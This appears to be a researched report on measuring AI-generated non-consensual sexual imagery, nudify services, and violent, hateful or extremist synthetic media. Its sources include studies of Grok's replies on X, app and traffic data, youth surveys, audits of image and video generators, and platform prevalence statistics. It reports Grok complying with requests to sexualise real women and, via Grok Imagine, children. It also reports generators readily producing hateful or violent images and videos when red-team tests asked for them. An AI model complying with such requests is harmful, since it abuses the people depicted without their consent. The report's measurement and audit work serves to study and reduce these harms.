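CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a photograph or invented a person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. A swimsuit picture that a woman requested of herself counts the same as one that a stranger made by altering another woman's photograph. The three million images are therefore not a count of NCII, although headlines and campaigners have often treated them as one.

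Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which give some indirect evidence about consent. Of these posts, 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post, so it is unlikely that most of the edits were people's requests for pictures of themselves. But the 97.5% figure covers every kind of mention, and only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

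The samples also exclude what people made in private. Grok has its own app and website, where X's restrictions on the public account did not apply. The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that users of a dark web forum boasted of using Grok Imagine, the company's separate image tool, to make sexual images of girls. IWF analysts confirmed finding criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to have been made with it. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not describe these conversations as a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate Grok's total output, but they suggest that the worst images were not on the public account.

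Bouchaud collected pictures on 2 January from the previous eight days, so the sample also excludes any that users or X had already removed. If users or X remove abusive pictures more often than harmless ones, samples taken afterwards understate the harmful share. None of these estimates measures how often people saw the images.

### A slower estimate from Delft

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology later produced a narrower and better documented estimate. They wanted to count conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. This meant examining the request, the original photograph and the result together, which CCDH had not done.

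The researchers used ten accounts to query Grok's public replies at random times each day, saving about twenty recent conversations each time. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them. The sample was only roughly random because each query returned about twenty conversations however busy Grok was, so conversations from busy hours were less likely to be selected. If abusive requests cluster in busy hours, the estimate will be too low.

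An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, then classified conversations by whether the user had requested such a picture and whether Grok had complied. It could process 50,041 of the conversations and flagged 2,643 as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, so the model's precision was 58%. Without the human review, the prevalence estimate would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

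Fontana and colleagues give the prevalence as 2.94% to 3.05%. The lower figure leaves out the 57 conversations in which users wrote as though they were the person in the picture, so this range is not a margin of error. The margin of error from sampling is wider, from about 2.9% to 3.2%. The total used to calculate the percentage matters far more than either range, since the same 1,526 cases make up only 0.07% of all the conversations collected.

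The drop from CCDH's 65% to the Delft team's 3% does not measure how far abuse fell. CCDH counted images by how they looked, including swimwear pictures that nobody had asked to sexualise, whereas the Delft team counted only images that followed an explicit request about a real person. The Delft data also cover only the period after X's restrictions, with no comparable figures from before.

The pictures from 1,436 conversations were no longer available for analysis. Users may have deleted them or X may have removed them, and in either case they could be more abusive than average. The prevalence across all 51,477 conversations would be 3.0% if none of the missing pictures were abusive and 5.8% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is much wider than the margin of sampling error.

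### A few users, many cases

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who asked Grok for an image.

| Users | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| The nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |

The nine most active users averaged about 34 cases each. Without their cases, the prevalence would fall from 3.05% to about 2.4%, a change four times the sampling margin. The formula for that margin assumes that conversations are independent, but a handful of people can shift the result depending on whether they are active that month, so the true uncertainty is larger than the margin.

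Repeat users probably account for a larger share of the abuse than the table shows. The researchers saw only part of Grok's activity, so someone who made five requests may appear in the sample once and be counted as a one-time user. Fontana and colleagues suggest that restricting the most persistent users could reduce the problem without ending it. Their data support this, since 44% of the cases came from users who appeared only once and the rest from repeat users.

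Most of the cases (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The second figure is reliable because the model judged apparent gender correctly for 99.5% of a sample of 200 targets checked by two researchers. It was only 52% accurate at judging whether a target was a celebrity, a politician, a content creator or a private person. The finding that 22.7% of targets were private individuals depends on those judgements. The researchers call that share conservative because the model may have put some private people in other categories, but it may also have labelled other people as private. The human checkers often disagreed about the same categories.

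### One miss in a hundred

The human review covered only flagged conversations. To look for cases the model had missed, three researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations and treated the majority label as correct. By those labels, the model had a recall of 98.5% for requests and 98.3% for compliance. In a sample this small, each figure corresponds to about one missed case; for example, finding 66 of 67 requests gives 98.5%.

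Those percentages, which suggest the model misses almost nothing, come from a sample in which half the conversations were flagged. In the full data, only 2,643 conversations were flagged and 47,398 were not. Each flagged conversation in the sample therefore represents about 26 in the full data, and each unflagged one represents about 474. One missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would imply about 474 missed cases in all.

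The published figures don't show how many genuine cases the model missed in the check. It missed one yes answer on each question, but these may have been in the same conversation or in two different ones. A conversation counts as a case only if the answer to both questions is yes, so the model could have missed zero, one or two cases. The table also shows what three missed cases would mean.

| Cases missed among the 100 unflagged | Implied misses among 47,398 | Total cases | Prevalence | Model's actual recall |
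|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,526 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 474 | 2,000 | 4.0% | 76% |
| 2 | 948 | 2,474 | 4.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 1,422 | 2,948 | 5.9% | 52% |

A single miss would raise the estimate by a third and cut the model's recall from 98% to 76%, but these are only central estimates. Finding one missed case in 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, which would put the prevalence between 3.1% and 8.2%. Finding no missed cases in the sample would not prove that the model had caught them all.

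Fontana and colleagues argue that the model probably missed few cases because its false-negative rate was so low, though they also list missed cases as a limitation. A check of 100 unflagged conversations is too small to support that argument. Their 3% is better read as an approximate lower estimate than as a central one, and even then it depends on the single reviewer. The three researchers who labelled the 200 conversations had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a stricter reviewer might have confirmed noticeably fewer than 1,526.

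Checking more unflagged conversations would narrow the range considerably. If the researchers labelled a random sample of 2,000 and found 20 missed cases, the prevalence would lie between about 3.6% and 4.4%. They limited the human review partly to spare colleagues from disturbing pictures. That is a good reason to have one person instead of three review the 2,643 flagged conversations, but it applies much less to the unflagged ones, since nearly all of them are harmless.

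## Estimating what is made in private: tools, traffic and surveys

The output of a nudify service or a model run on a private computer is rarely public, unlike Grok's replies on X, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as visits to the services, their advertising and income, the custom models people share, and survey answers.

### Visits to nudify services

The widest survey of these services is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse. Its analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked each site by hand. They found 181 websites where a user could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised image or video. For ethical reasons they generated no images, and they have no data on how many the sites produce.

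SimilarWeb, a company that models visits to websites instead of observing them directly, estimated that the sites had 40.1 million "unique visitors" a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and that the busiest had over 9 million. The total leaves out 21 sites for which SimilarWeb had no data, but double counting is probably a larger error. Analytics firms generally recognise browsers or devices, not people, and adding up visitors across sites counts the same person once for each site. Someone who tries three services on both a phone and a laptop could count as six visitors.

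A visit is a single session on a site, so one person can make many. The ten busiest sites in ISD's data had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Visit counts are a poor guide to how many images are made. Suppose 50 people make 100 visits between them. Forty upload nothing, and the other ten make five pictures each, for a total of 50. If one more person then makes 500 pictures in a single visit, the total rises to 550 pictures, while the number of visits rises only from 100 to 101.

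ISD also found that just over half of visits to the ten sites were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. A quarter came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. Social media accounted for 5.8 million visits, including 1.82 million from YouTube, 1.3 million from X, and 0.4 to 0.7 million each from Reddit, Facebook and Instagram. The social media figures are probably too low, because a person who sees a service in a video and types its address counts as a direct visitor. Links opened in private messaging apps often count as direct visits too.

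Social media sent over 5.7 million visits to the ten nudify sites. YouTube and X together sent 3.1 million of these, about 2% of the sites' traffic. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) misreports this finding, saying that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to nudify apps.

### Whether traffic is growing

Several groups have published monthly totals, each using its own list of sites. ISD cites a 2023 investigation by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and 404 Media reports the total from an earlier ISD study. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 sites for the publication Indicator in July 2025. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* reports 18.5 million visitors to those sites over six months, but the number is more plausible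 as a monthly average. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites alone had more than 10 million visits in October 2025.

| Count | Sites | Monthly total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million | Unique visitors |
| Earlier ISD study, 2025 | 31 | 21 million | Visits |
| Lakatos, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million (probably) | Visitors |
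| ISD, 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | Unique visitors |

The rise from 24 million to 40.1 million visitors may well reflect a growing market, as ISD infers, but a more thorough search of an unchanged market could produce the same rise. ISD's list of sites is five times as long as Graphika's, and the average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to 220,000.

Following the same sites over time avoids this problem. Indicator did this for its ten leading sites and found that traffic rose by 4% in six months. This method has the opposite weakness, because it misses customers who move to a new service or follow an old one to a new address. Customers do seem to switch, since one well-known service more than doubled its visits during 2025 while the total for the ten barely changed.

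The choice of sites also affects the measured level of traffic. ISD's ten busiest sites had about five times the monthly traffic of Indicator's ten. Publicity about Grok in January may have sent more people to such sites, but ISD also included face-swapping, clothes-changing and general editing tools if they could produce sexual images. Many visitors to those tools may have wanted something harmless.

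### Advertisements, apps and income

In Meta's public ad library, ISD found more than 600 identical ads for one nudify tool, posted between April and July 2025. Indicator found over 25,000 ads for such tools on Facebook and Instagram that year. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counts another 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of these, but 5,909 of the 11,336 ads were for domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with the company.

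Meta's own count is far higher, at over 344,000 such advertisements removed between November and January, according to Indicator's *Briefing*. Outsiders find only the advertisements they know how to search for, and advertisers have learned to avoid the obvious words. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for Graphika, describes advertisements that hint at undressing with censored pictures and phrases such as "spicy" videos. Some linked to sites designed to show automated checkers a harmless page. A count that relied on words like "undress" would fall as advertisers switched to hints, even if they bought just as many advertisements.

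Mentions on social media are also a poor measure of interest. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 290,000 mentions of these tools on X over five years, with a spike in 2023 that came largely from suspected automated advertising. Patane traced promotion of one service to about 45,000 accounts that were very likely automated or inauthentic. These accounts posted more than 74,000 times in eleven months, and the ten that were most active in one week drew almost no response.

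Even a genuine request may not produce a picture. ISD found over 428,000 posts on X asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, including more than 15,000 in March. ISD thought Grok had stopped complying by then, but the Delft team's confirmed cases from February and March show that Grok still sometimes complied.

Download figures for apps are easy to misread too. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress or sexualise women in photographs. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* notes that 38 were on both, which makes 64 different apps. The watchdog could only estimate their total downloads, at more than 705 million, because Apple doesn't publish download counts and Google Play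 shows only broad ranges. The total is so large that it probably includes many downloads by people who wanted an ordinary photo editor.

ISD searched both app stores in March 2026 using common terms for nudify apps and found many. It repeated the searches in June, found none, and concluded that both companies had acted. This is good evidence that openly labelled apps had gone but, as ISD warns, it reveals little about face-swappers and photo editors that can do the same thing under another description.

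Revenue should track actual use more closely than downloads do, because customers usually pay to make something. Lakatos produced what Indicator believes is the first estimate of these websites' revenue. Thred reports it as roughly $36 million a year for the 85 sites. ISD found prices from about $0.10 to $1 a picture, so $36 million would buy between 36 million and 360 million pictures. The true number could be higher, because most services give new users a few free pictures, or lower, because some customers buy videos or never use all their credits.

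The services' own figures may be unreliable. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40%, to people who send it customers. If that were true, those customers would have spent at least $6.5 million. Patane could not verify the claim, and the service has a reason to exaggerate, since it uses the figure to recruit more promoters.

### Shared models and deepfake sites

People who run a model on their own computer don't appear in these traffic or sales figures, but many of them download custom models made by others, and public repositories record the downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected data on all 34,439 models that users of the repository Civitai had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. Uploaders use this tag for models that reproduce a particular person's likeness. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times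 in total, an average of about 430 times each.

The tag also covers models of people who are not celebrities, including one of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The models came from 2,804 users, half of whom had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975. In a separate set of 2,083 such models from Civitai and another repository, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

The number of these models that people use to make sexual images is much less certain. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and a model without such a tag may be just as able to make nudes. But a likeness model can also make ordinary portraits, so counting all 34,439 as NCII tools would overstate the number. The count also misses models that people share privately.

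Download counts also can't show how many images people make, because one person may download a model and never use it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues say that the repositories' data cannot show how much NCII people generate.

The Internet Watch Foundation's count of 202 models in December 2025 is far smaller, but it covers only one dark web forum and only models made for child sexual abuse imagery. Some reproduced the likenesses of child actors, influencers or sports celebrities, and others generated images of particular sexual acts. People can pass the files on privately and keep using them after the forum has gone. The count measures the range of models on the forum but not how many people had copies.

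Before nudify services became common, researchers often studied sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. The best known, MrDeepfakes, hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in late 2023. News reports put the total at nearly 70,000 around the time it closed in 2025. Its users posted videos for an audience, and Indicator associates the site with attacks on prominent women. A fake nude of a classmate that stayed on one boy's phone would not have appeared there, so the site's size was a poor guide to private use even then.

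### What young people report in surveys

Surveys can reveal private cases. The best-known American figures come from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of teenagers said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes. According to Thred's *Study reveals explicit deepfakes are rife among US teens*, Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in October 2024, more than 700 of them under 18.

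Thorn asked about the subject again in late 2025, in an online survey of 1,003 children aged 9 to 17, including 657 teenagers, described in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Of the teenagers, 4% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them, according to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm*.

Other surveys have produced very different rates. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports on a George Mason University study. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) covers a nationally representative American sample and also includes questions about making such images.

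| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | Over 700 US teenagers, 13–17 | Being a direct victim of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 | 657 US teenagers, 13–17 | Deepfake nudes made of them | 4% |
| George Mason University | 557 US teenagers, 13–18 | Non-consensual sexual images made of them with AI | Over a third |
| Save the Children | Young people in Spain | Being the target of a deepfake nude while a minor | One in five |
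| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,314 US teenagers, 13–17 | Having made AI sexual content of any kind | 8% |

The drop from 6% to 4% in Thorn's surveys is not good evidence of a decline. Even if both samples were random, chance alone could produce a gap of about 2.3 percentage points. They were not random, because Thorn recruits from panels of people who have signed up to take surveys.

Common Sense Media's data give a rate similar to Thorn's. About 45% of the teenagers it surveyed had seen sexual content that they believed was AI-generated, and 11% or 12% of that group, about 5% of all the teenagers, had seen such content of themselves. Some of them may have made the pictures themselves, and other teenagers may appear in pictures they have not seen, but the similarity is reassuring because the two surveys recruited their samples differently.

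The gap between these rates and George Mason's "over a third" is too large to be chance, since that figure has a sampling margin of about four points. Differences in recruitment or in the questions more likely explain it. Until someone asks both kinds of sample the same questions, a rate of around 5% for American teenagers is better supported than 33%.

The largest international estimate comes from household surveys that UNICEF ran with the polling company Ipsos in 11 countries, interviewing one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer in each home. Projecting from the sample to all children in those countries gives at least 1.2 million who had images of them turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF USA incorrectly describes this projection as the number of children who "disclosed" this. In some of the countries the rate was one in 25, similar to Thorn's 4%, but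 UNICEF asked about the past year, while Thorn asked about any time in a child's life.

All these surveys cover children or young people, so they can't show how many adults are victims, although adult women are the main targets in the advertising for nudify services.

### Mistaken answers and unknown victims

When an event is rare, a few wrong answers can inflate a survey's estimate, just as false alarms inflate a detector's count. Suppose 1,000 teenagers take a survey and ten are victims, a true rate of 1%. Some of the other 990 will wrongly say yes because they are rushing, joking or thinking of ordinary photo editing. Some victims will say no because they don't know a picture exists.

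| Errors | Yes from the 10 victims | Yes from the 990 others | Rate in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| 2% of the others say yes by mistake | 10 | 20 | 3% |
| The same, and half the victims don't know | 5 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 0.5% of the others say yes by mistake, and half the victims don't know | 5 | 5 | 1% |

In the second row, 98% of non-victims answer correctly, but the survey's estimate is still three times the true rate. In the last row, half of the people who say yes are not victims, and the estimate is right only because the errors happen to cancel out.

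Thorn's 4% represents only about 26 teenagers. If 1% of non-victims had said yes by mistake, about six of those 26 answers would be wrong. Thorn tries to prevent this with "red herring" questions that catch inattentive people, limits on how fast someone can answer, and checks for bots. Carelessness is a much weaker explanation for the George Mason result, because if the true rate were 5%, about 30% of non-victims would have had to answer wrongly to produce it.

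Surveys of victims can't count people who don't know they are victims, such as a woman whose former colleague makes a nude picture of her and keeps it to himself. Embarrassment lowers the count further, as Thorn acknowledges. Thorn also recruits children through their parents, so some may worry about who will see their answers.

Asking the makers could reveal some of these hidden cases. Common Sense Media asked teenagers, "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" Eight per cent said they had done so themselves (11% of boys and 4% of girls). But the survey's definition included fictional characters, pictures of oneself and people in suggestive clothing, so 8% is not the share who made NCII. People who make illegal pictures also have good reason to deny it. Even if the share of makers were accurate, it would not give the number of victims, because one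 maker can target many people. At one New Jersey high school in 2023, a group of boys made fake nudes of more than 30 girls.

Some surveys ask about other people's behaviour, which is easier to report than one's own. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes and Young People*, 11% of 1,040 children surveyed in 2023 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a British survey in which 12% of teenagers had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

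The share of people who say they know of a case doesn't show how many have made a picture or been a victim, because many people can know about the same case. If one boy in a school of 1,000 makes a picture of one girl and 300 pupils hear about it, 30% of the school could truthfully report knowing of a case, although only 0.1% of pupils had made a picture and 0.1% were victims.

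## Violent, gory and extremist images

Violent, hateful or extremist synthetic imagery is much less well measured than sexual imagery. Researchers have tested how readily image and video generators produce it, and journalists have counted fakes from particular wars. The evidence on graphic violence, cruelty and self-harm consists of case reports and small tests. Large platforms publish estimates of how often users see graphic violence, but these combine AI-generated material with ordinary photographs and film.

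### What the generators produce on request

*AnimalFarm* (2026) audited image generators using 14,250 requests for hateful pictures of human-like characters, such as talking animals. The models returned a picture for 92.1% of the requests, and 95.9% of those pictures were hateful, so 88.3% of the requests succeeded. This slightly understates how often the models complied, because the total includes follow-up requests that the researchers never sent after a first attempt failed. GPT Image 2 returned a picture least often, for about two thirds of text-only requests, but all of those pictures were hateful.

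The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave four video generators the same 50 hateful or violent prompts between August and October 2025. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra refused two, and the older Sora 1 refused none. Sora 2's improvement over Sora 1 may be partly specific to this test, because ADL had shared some of the prompts with OpenAI earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused several of those.

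The campaign group Ekō tested Sora 2 from teenagers' accounts. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* describes 22 harmful videos, including some that explicitly suggested self-harm. The test shows that a teenager could get such material from the tool, but it does not measure how many teenagers do.

### Extremist groups

Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to turn texts into audio, make newscasts and show dead ideologues in new videos. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), an ISD study of 500 accounts, channels and websites, describes these uses but doesn't count them. Most of its widely viewed examples are clips of Islamic State's official footage. One TikTok account drew more than 283,000 views with excerpts from videos that were about ten years old, so supporters can reach large audiences without AI. Some also rebuild propaganda scenes in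 the games Roblox and Minecraft, which a careless researcher could count as AI output.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), argue that AI has made some terrorist activities more efficient without fundamentally changing the threat. They quote a description of terrorists' use of AI so far as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". One reason may be that supporters regard AI-generated propaganda as inauthentic, especially in jihadist movements that value religious authority. Terrorists may also fear that AI tools expose them to surveillance. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also describes "slow, piecemeal adoption".

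The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls generative AI a "force multiplier" for terrorist propaganda, citing AI news videos that Islamic State produced in several languages within days of major events. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaret and Clarke argue that AI makes the likelier scenarios only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up. The examples show that extremist groups use AI, but evidence that it has won them more recruits is still lacking.

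The few numbers on extremist images come from small or unusual samples. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) examined 66 AI-generated images from /pol/, a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan. It classed 28.8% as racist, 28.8% as antisemitic and 9.1% as Nazi-related, with some images able to count in more than one category. In a sample this small, chance could move the first two figures by about 11 percentage points. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) mentions Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's pictures but doesn't say how much.

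These studies describe what AI images contain. To measure how much extremist imagery is AI-generated, researchers would have to examine all the images in a set of extremist channels. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) used this approach for posts on X about the US election and found that 12.3% of the images were AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them, so a similar study of extremist channels could give very different results depending on whether it included the most active accounts.

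### Fabricated scenes of war

The best counts of fabricated war scenes come from journalists. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI images and videos from the first two weeks of the 2026 war. This count is a minimum and excludes copies.

According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, these fakes reached an audience of millions. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* reports that the examples BBC Verify found drew hundreds of millions of views. The two figures are compatible, since they cover different collections and one person can view many videos.

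It is less clear how much AI has increased the total amount of wartime deception. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that AI made up only a small fraction of the misleading material early in the Israel-Hamas war. In the first days of the 2026 war, a BBC Verify journalist quoted in EBU's *AI on the frontlines* thought it might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes. But Dale's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* points out that old-fashioned fakes were spreading too, including mislabelled film and video-game clips. A count of AI fakes alone can't show whether they replaced old-fashioned ones or added to them.

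An AI-generated scene can also depict a real event. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, gives an example in its decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). During the war of June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated.

The decision concerned a Facebook video that showed invented destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa and had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. A classifier also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because Meta flags more material than they can handle.

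### Graphic violence and cruelty

The case reports on graphic violence mostly concern single accounts or trends. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes a channel that YouTube removed only after the news site asked about it. Landymore's *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel Filled With Videos of Women* reports that the channel had by then posted 27 videos and drawn more than 175,000 views in about three months. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* covers accounts on X and TikTok, one of which had posted dozens of videos since mid-October 2025.

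These cases show that the material exists and that platforms sometimes miss it for months, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because reporters look for disturbing accounts and write about the worst they find.

### Measuring harm by views

Several large platforms estimate the share of views that are of content breaking their rules. Meta calls this prevalence, while Snap and YouTube call it the violative view rate. A platform samples views, has reviewers or software label the content seen in each, and divides the number of violating views by the number sampled. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

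Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are graphic. If the graphic posts get 10 views each and the others get 1,000 each, graphic posts make up 1% of posts but only 0.01% of views. If one of the graphic posts then reaches 100,000 views, their share of views rises to about 1%, while their share of posts stays the same.

Views of posts that break policy are rare, so a simple random sample wastes most of the labelling effort on harmless posts. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest's software samples risky-looking posts more often, then gives each of them less weight in the estimate to compensate. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest keeps the resulting prevalence figures confidential.

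Dobi and colleagues also give a standard correction for labelling mistakes, which can greatly inflate such low rates:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If a labeller flags 0.20% of views as violations, catching 90% of actual violations and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless views, the true prevalence is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (90 − 0.10), or about 0.11%, just over half the measured figure.

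### The published figures

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. The earlier figures and Meta's explanations come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

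| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of violating content; efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

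The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but Meta attributes much of that rise to a change in how reviewers labelled the samples. A change in measurement may also explain part of the latest increase, because Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. On Instagram, the share rose from 0.09–0.10% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026.

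Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives much lower rates for the second half of 2025. Threats and violence accounted for 0.00233% of views of Snaps and Stories, self-harm and suicide for 0.00015%, and terrorism and violent extremism for 0.00003%. Facebook's rate for graphic content is more than 60 times Snap's rate for violence, but Snap's category also includes threats, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more gore Facebook users see.

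Even one company's rate can change when its rules change. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

A broader definition of harm produces very different figures. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up accounts with stated ages from 13 to 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts only scrolled through the videos TikTok showed them. Google's Gemini classified about 23% to 49% of a sample of these videos as harmful, depending on the country and stated age.

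The 13 categories included alcohol and gambling, but the largest was sexually suggestive videos. Gemini's agreement with native speakers was only moderate (kappa = 0.42). Its safety filters blocked it from assessing 1.1% of the videos, which probably removed some of the most explicit ones from the count.

### A small share of a very large number

One in 500 Facebook views (0.2%) is of graphic content that violates the platform's rules. Someone who sees 250 posts a day would see such a post every two days on average, though some people will see far more and others almost none.

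Meta doesn't give the total number of views alongside these percentages, but it says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Suppose there were 200 billion pieces in the last quarter of 2025, with an average of only one view each. Even at Instagram's lower rate of 0.09%, that would be 180 million views of violating graphic content, or about two million a day.

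Meta does not separate synthetic from photographic material, so it would publish the same prevalence figure whether AI made 1% of that content by views (1.8 million views of synthetic gore) or half of it (90 million). Snap does not separate them either.

TikTok is a partial exception. Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 1.8% of them (about 3.2 million) for involving edited media or AI-generated content. Most of those 3.2 million videos may have had nothing to do with violence. The count also covers only one rule, so it may leave out some violent AI videos, such as one of a shooting that TikTok removed under its rules on violent content instead.

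Some material would be hard to classify as either real or AI-generated. 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* describes people using an AI tool to make footage of real killings look like scenes from an animated film.

The figures also leave out content that the rules allow. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company permits some graphic content that raises awareness of current events, sometimes behind a warning and hidden from under-18s. Exceptions for news, art and fiction have the same effect on any platform, because views of a permitted video don't add to the violating share. Meta decided that the Haifa video broke none of its rules on misinformation, so its 700,000 views would not have counted as violating either.

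### Whether it deserves the same removal effort

The argument for treating this material like sexual images of real people is clearest when it targets someone. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* reproduces parts of a New York Times article on AI-assisted threats, including a case in which a deepfake of a student with a gun sent a high school into lockdown. If a stalker sends a woman a realistic picture of her murder, she hasn't consented to it, just as she wouldn't have consented to a fake nude. Measuring prevalence by views would give the picture almost no weight, because she may be the only person who sees it.

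Videos of invented victims can also do harm. The Independent reports concern that the YouTube shooting videos fuel misogynistic abuse. Hateful videos can also reach large audiences. *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* (Richards, 2025) describes their spread on TikTok.

The argument against equal effort is that violent images have many more legitimate uses than NCII. A picture of a massacre may be journalism, a film scene or a protest against the killing, so a moderator needs to know its context. The Oversight Board holds that misleading AI output is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression, and it wanted Meta to label the Haifa video "High Risk AI" instead of removing it. Wrongful removals are a particular danger in wartime, when real footage may be evidence. Meta estimates that its precision on Facebook is about 91% across all its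 policies, so roughly one removal in eleven is a mistake.

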